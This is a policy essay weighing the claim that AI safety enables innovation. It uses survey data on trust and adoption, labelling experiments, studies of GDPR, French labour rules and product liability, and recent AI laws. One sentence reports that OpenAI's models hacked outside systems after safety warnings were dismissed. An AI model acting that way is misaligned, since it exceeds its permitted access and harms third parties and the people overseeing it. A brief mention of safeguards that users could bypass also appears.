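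Supporters can answer that they never said innovation was the only reason for safety, and Sunak and Teo did also talk about preventing harm. But a minister who has spent years telling voters that safety enables innovation will have a harder time defending a safety measure that doesn't.

They can also point out that a pause in development need not interrupt adoption. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's pause affected only its internal work, while ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running. Customers could still find new uses for the existing models. So the enabling claim might hold for adoption even while frontier development slows, particularly if the slowdown makes customers more confident.

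### Could a short delay prevent a long halt?

The most ambitious reply is that slowing down is good for innovation, because a short delay now could prevent a disaster that might lead governments to stop AI development for years.

If only development time matters, the delay is worthwhile when it is shorter than the time it is expected to save, which is the length of the halt multiplied by how much the delay reduces the chance of a halt.

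OpenAI's pause lasted about 11 days. If a disaster would lead to a two-year halt, the pause would be worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of that disaster by just over 1.5 percentage points. That is a small reduction, though a single short pause may not have achieved it.

Amodei proposed a longer slowdown, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. To save time overall, a one-year delay would have to cut the chance of a two-year halt by more than 50 percentage points, which is implausible unless disaster is already more likely than not. For a ten-year halt, the cut would have to exceed ten points. So the reply works for brief pauses but is much weaker for the slowdown Amodei proposed, unless the halt would be very long.

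It is also unclear whether a disaster would lead to a long halt. The incidents of summer 2026 led to pauses of days or weeks, most of them voluntary, and Trump refused to slow AI development in response. The US government did ban two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar reports that the ban lasted a couple of weeks. Weak safeguards, or at least the fear of them, did therefore shut a developer out of its market, but only briefly. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people might well provoke a much stronger reaction, but none has happened, so any estimate of how long the halt would last is a guess.

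More importantly, the calculation counts a disaster only as lost development time. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people and led to a six-month halt would count as a loss of six months. By that measure, a one-year delay that was certain to prevent the epidemic would be a mistake. Hardly anyone believes this, which suggests that most people who support the delay care mainly about the million deaths.

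Amodei thinks competition can help spread safety practices. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good safety practices attract recruits and customers and its rivals copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals are copying inadequate standards while the whole field speeds up. Recruits and customers can also reward a practice only if they know and care about it.

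### Trust without trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Officials who say that safety measures build trust often assume that the two rise together. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt challenge that assumption in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), arguing that the Act confuses whether a system is trustworthy with whether its risks are acceptable. When regulators decide that a risk is acceptable, the people exposed to it may have good reasons to disagree, and the decision doesn't in itself make the system more reliable.

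Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed research on trust in the public sector's use of AI and concluded that it was uncertain whether the EU could produce trust through the AI Act. They also warned that people's trust in AI systems might not match how trustworthy those systems are. People may then refuse a system that would have helped them, or rely on one that harms them.

An invented example shows why the second error matters for the enabling claim. Suppose 40 clinics each use an AI system on 1,000 patients a year, and it gives harmful advice to 1% of them. That is 400 patients. A government then introduces a safety label that reassures clinics but changes nothing in the system, and 20 more clinics adopt it. Adoption has risen by half, so the enabling claim looks like a success, but the number of patients who get harmful advice has risen by half too, to 600. To keep the number at 400, the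 label would have to come with improvements that cut the error rate by a third. (If doctors without the system made even more mistakes, wider use would still be good for patients.)

Distrust can therefore be correct, and a government that sees it only as an obstacle to adoption will try to fix the wrong thing. People also can't always act on their distrust. If a government uses a biased system to screen housing benefit applications, applicants can't apply to a different government instead.

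The White House accord is a good example of reassurance offered before there is evidence to support it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. On the same day, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord may lead to better safety practices, but anyone who trusted the companies more that afternoon was relying on a promise that Trump called "morally binding", before any auditor had checked whether they kept it.

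Supporters' best answer is that good assurance leads buyers to trust the systems that deserve it, since it lets them reject the bad ones. Some of the officials already worry about false reassurance, including Newsom in vetoing SB 1047 and Teo in explaining Singapore's caution about broad rules. Amodei's embedded evaluators also fit this answer, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, which a company can more easily make look better than it is.

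False reassurance may also be short-lived, since customers will stop believing a label once they discover that it means nothing. But they may not discover this if the failures are hard to notice. A crash at an airport is obvious, but an applicant who loses a loan because of a biased system will usually get only a rejection letter.

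## What the evidence shows on trust, adoption and the cost of rules

Supporters and critics of the claim that AI safety enables innovation disagree on three factual questions: whether distrust keeps people from using AI, whether safety measures get them to use it more, and whether rules reduce innovation. Surveys cover the first question in detail. The evidence on the second comes mostly from small experiments with imaginary products, and the best evidence on the third comes from industries other than AI.

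### Does distrust hold back adoption?

People who trust AI more also use it more. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries and found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use. Statistically, differences in trust account for about 23% of the differences in use. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, partly funded the study, but a University of Melbourne team ran it independently. The survey can't show which causes which. Distrust may put people off AI, but people who use it every day and find it helpful may also come to trust it.

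The trend over time is harder to reconcile with the idea that distrust is a major obstacle to adoption. Gillespie and colleagues compared answers from 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI more than doubled, from 34% to 71%, while trust in AI fell in most of those countries. Use might have grown even faster if trust had held steady.

The United States shows the same pattern. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, so the true increase may be somewhat different. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic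 about AI than older adults, even though younger adults use it more. Six in ten people who didn't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy. By September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users.

Much of this use carries little risk. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can still ask it for a recipe and ignore a bad answer, but a hospital that relies on one for diagnoses can't ignore its mistakes so easily. The officials who say safety enables innovation are mostly thinking of high-stakes uses like diagnosis, so the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users doesn't refute their claim.

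Attitudes do seem to matter more when people ask about their health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. Among people more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used chatbots for health, against 21% of those more concerned than excited. Some of that gap may come from age, education and income, which also affect who uses chatbots for health. Some people may also have become excited about AI because they had good experiences with chatbots. And a patient looking up a lab result at home is making a very different decision from a hospital buying a system.

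### What firms say stops them

Surveys of firms come closer to the decisions that matter, but their results depend heavily on how questions are worded and who answers them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at 17% to 20%. Davis et al. surveyed senior executives in four countries and found a share of 69%. They warned that survey design can change the estimate almost tenfold.

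The reasons firms give for not using AI vary just as much.

*AI Adoption Research*, by the government's technology department (DSIT), drew on phone interviews with 3,500 British businesses in early 2025. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, used a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms. Leaver's *AI adoption insights* (2026) reported on monthly surveys of at least 400 small and medium Australian businesses.

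| Survey | Who gave reasons | Distrust and ethics | No use for AI | Lack of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, Britain | All businesses, including AI users recalling past obstacles | 22% (ethical concerns) | 71% | 60% |
| Ferrando and colleagues, euro area | Firms with no, infrequent or moderate use | 13% (distrust of results); 19% (data, privacy and ethics) | 16% | 25% |
| Leaver, Australia | Small and medium firms not planning to adopt | About 65% (distrust, or wanting to keep human control) | 54% | 19% (don't know how to use it) |

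The Australian figure is the best survey evidence that distrust holds firms back, but it combines owners who think AI makes bad decisions with owners who simply want people to make the decisions. A certificate might reassure the first group but would do much less for the second.

DSIT described ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, but this supports the enabling claim less than it appears to, because DSIT asked firms to rate only the barriers they had already named. Of the 22% that named ethics, 80% called it significant, which comes to about 18% of all businesses. By the same calculation, about 44% of all businesses called having no use for AI a significant barrier. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said that their worries about trust hadn't prevented or delayed their use of AI.

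A safety measure is most likely to help a firm that considered AI and then decided against it. In 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, asked such firms why. About 70% cited a lack of skills, 54% unclear legal consequences, and 53% privacy and data protection, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026) from BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce. Euronews (2026) reported much lower Eurostat figures, such as 10.5% of medium-sized companies citing a lack of expertise, probably because it counted all companies of that size, including those already using AI.

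Clearer rules and better privacy protection might lead some of the firms that came close to adopting AI to adopt it. In Britain, 43% of businesses that planned to adopt AI named unclear regulation as an obstacle, compared with 28% of all businesses.

Distrust doesn't always come from ignorance. In the euro area, 23% of technology and research firms cited distrust of AI's results, more than in any other sector, though they are also among the heaviest users. More reliable systems would reassure these firms, but better information about AI might not.

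These surveys are least useful for the sectors where the enabling claim is most plausible. DSIT left public administration, education and health out of its sample. It did cover finance, where 81% of the firms that named unclear regulation as a barrier said it was a significant one. But asking firms what stops them can't show whether a bank or a hospital would have bought a system if someone had tested it first.

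### Do safety measures raise trust or use?

Gillespie and colleagues asked about eight safety measures, including human oversight, monitoring for accuracy and laws on responsible use. On average, 83% of people said that such measures would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Testing by an independent third party, which Singapore has put so much work into, came last at 74%. People can easily say yes to a question like this, because they don't have to give up anything for the extra safety.

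In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of trust in AI, the strongest predictor by far was confidence in institutions, meaning a belief that current laws are adequate and that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest. Its effect was 0.62 on a standardised scale, against −0.08 for worry about AI's risks. This is weaker support for regulation as a way to build trust than it appears, because 83% of people in the same survey knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, so most of them can't have been judging any particular law. The link may exist mostly because people who trust institutions in general also trust AI, in which case a new law that few people hear about wouldn't change much.

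Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers decide at random who sees a safety label. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people read about AI systems with or without a label certifying them as trustworthy. The label increased trust and people's stated intention to use the system, whether the stakes were high or low. A label that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than a plain one. The first experiment recruited 128 participants through social media and direct messages. Their average age was 28, and most lived in Germany.

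*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) had already found a similar effect on trust and willingness to use AI in a more representative sample of 302 people.

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested labels with three grades for privacy and data security. The 102 participants rated an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant, first without a label and then with one. Trust and the extra amount people said they would pay both rose with the grade. Participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with the middle grade. Honest grading would therefore reduce trust in the worst products, as it should, but it could also reduce adoption if most products turned out to be bad.

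All three studies measured what people said they would do. No participant had to buy a fridge, share real medical records or rely on a bad answer. People in an experiment also have little to look at except the label, while a real buyer sees the price, the brand and what colleagues are using. The effect on actual purchases could be much smaller.

The experiments also varied the products' labels rather than their safety, because the products were imaginary. They show that reassurance works even with no safety behind it. This supports the first step of the enabling claim, but it is also what worries Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt.

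De Almeida and colleagues found another complication. Seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled ones less and intend to use them less. A labelling scheme could therefore move customers from one system to another without increasing adoption overall. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a label raises willingness to use a system from 50% to 60%, but lowers it to 45% for every system without one. Average willingness then rises only if more than a third of systems carry the label. If an expensive certificate is within reach of only a tenth of developers, the scheme reduces average willingness to use AI. (That may be a good result if the other systems are dangerous, but it isn't more adoption.)

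### Do rules reduce innovation?

Europe regulates digital technology more strictly than the United States and has produced far fewer large technology companies. Vance and others blame the rules, but Bradford (2024) argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that the gap has other causes. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarises four of them. The European market is still divided by national differences. Startups depend on cautious banks rather than venture capital. Harsh bankruptcy laws and a dislike of risk make the consequences of failure severe. Immigration rules keep talented foreigners out.

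Bradford's best argument is that Europe was already failing to produce leading technology companies before about 2010, when EU rules weren't yet very different from American ones. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* makes a similar case about AI, noting that about three-quarters of AI venture capital in 2025 went to American firms. But investors may partly be avoiding European rules, so this figure doesn't fully separate the effect of capital from the effect of regulation.

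Tal Zarsky, who reviewed Bradford's article for Jotwell, thinks each of the arguments against blaming regulation can be countered. The argument about timing, for instance, shows that something else held Europe back before 2010, but the later rules could still have done harm. Zarsky expects Europe's limits on using data to have a significant effect on AI development there.

Three of Bradford's four causes also involve law: bankruptcy law, immigration law and differences between national rules. The article is therefore hardly evidence that rules don't affect innovation, but it does suggest that digital regulation may matter less than other laws. That is enough to defend the compatibility claim, and Bradford accepts that digital rules can sometimes hinder innovation.

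Comparing continents will probably never settle this, because continents differ in too many ways. Studies of particular rules are more informative, and three of them reach quite different results.

The study most discouraging for supporters of the claim is about phone apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, fewer new apps mean fewer hits as well as fewer failures. Their model of the market implied that the law would reduce total app use by about a third in the long run.

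That last estimate is a problem for the enabling claim. If privacy rules made people confident enough to use more apps, the gain was too small to make up for the loss of choice. But the estimate depends on the model, and the study didn't put a value on privacy. The law also affected so much of the market that no unaffected group of apps was left for a clean comparison. Zarsky calls the wider research on the law inconclusive, with some studies finding less cutting-edge innovation but more innovation in compliance-oriented sectors.

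Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found a smaller loss. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, so a firm with 49 has a reason not to grow. Using administrative data on French firms, they found that firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and that their innovation responded less when demand for their products rose. Using a model, they estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. The rules reduced small improvements but did not seem to affect radical inventions. Because the rules were not meant to make products safer or customers more confident, the study does not test whether a safety rule brings benefits that offset the lost innovation.

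SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could work the same way, giving a company that earns $490 million a reason to stay below it. But very few frontier developers are near that threshold, and publishing a safety framework is a small burden compared with the benefit of another $10 million in sales.

Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) came closest to finding what the enabling claim predicts. It compared American manufacturers with different costs from liability for harm caused by their products. Higher liability costs were associated with more spending on product research at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average firm in the sample, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

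A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries has a reason to design a safer product, and designing one takes research. But if the payments become large enough, the manufacturer may be better off abandoning the product. The same could be true of AI developers, but the study can't be used to estimate the level of liability at which AI research would start to fall. Frontier models could also cause much larger losses than most manufactured goods. And more research spending doesn't always lead to more or better products.

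These studies show that a rule's effect on innovation depends on how much the rule costs, whom it covers, and whether a company can meet it by improving its product. They don't produce a single number that applies to AI. A voluntary test of a hospital chatbot and a law that bans the release of a frontier model are both safety measures, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on innovation.

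### What AI laws have shown so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so any effect on new companies or products has had little time to appear. Its direct costs are probably small for the companies it covers. The penalty for a violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and several leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before the law required them.

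Because the law imposes only a small burden, it is a weak test of the claim that AI safety enables innovation. If California's AI industry keeps growing, that will mostly show that a small burden does little harm, not that a compulsory delay or a strict licensing system would be equally harmless.

It would be just as unfair to count SB 53 as a failure for the enabling claim if adoption didn't rise, because the law deals with catastrophic risks, while the people and firms in the surveys worried about privacy, accuracy and legal uncertainty. A hospital can't learn how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong from a published plan for preventing a biological attack. A fair test of whether safety measures increase adoption would need a law that addresses the worries holding buyers back, and buyers who know about it.

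South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, comes closer. It covers "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending, and requires labels on AI-generated content. Shortly before it took effect, a survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, found that nearly all the AI startups it asked were unprepared. That suggests startups would have work to do, but it doesn't measure how much the work costs or whether anyone cancelled a product. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so any effects in 2026 are those of the law without fines.

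The EU AI Act has much stricter rules for high-risk systems, but the EU decided to postpone them. BCCI reports that the European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and that some countries hadn't yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce the cost to business.

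Critics can fairly point out that even the EU thought its timetable would be too expensive. But supporters of clear rules can also cite the delay as support, since a company can't design a product to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet. The delay also makes firms wait longer to learn what the law will require. More than half of the firms that had considered AI and decided against it were already citing unclear legal consequences.
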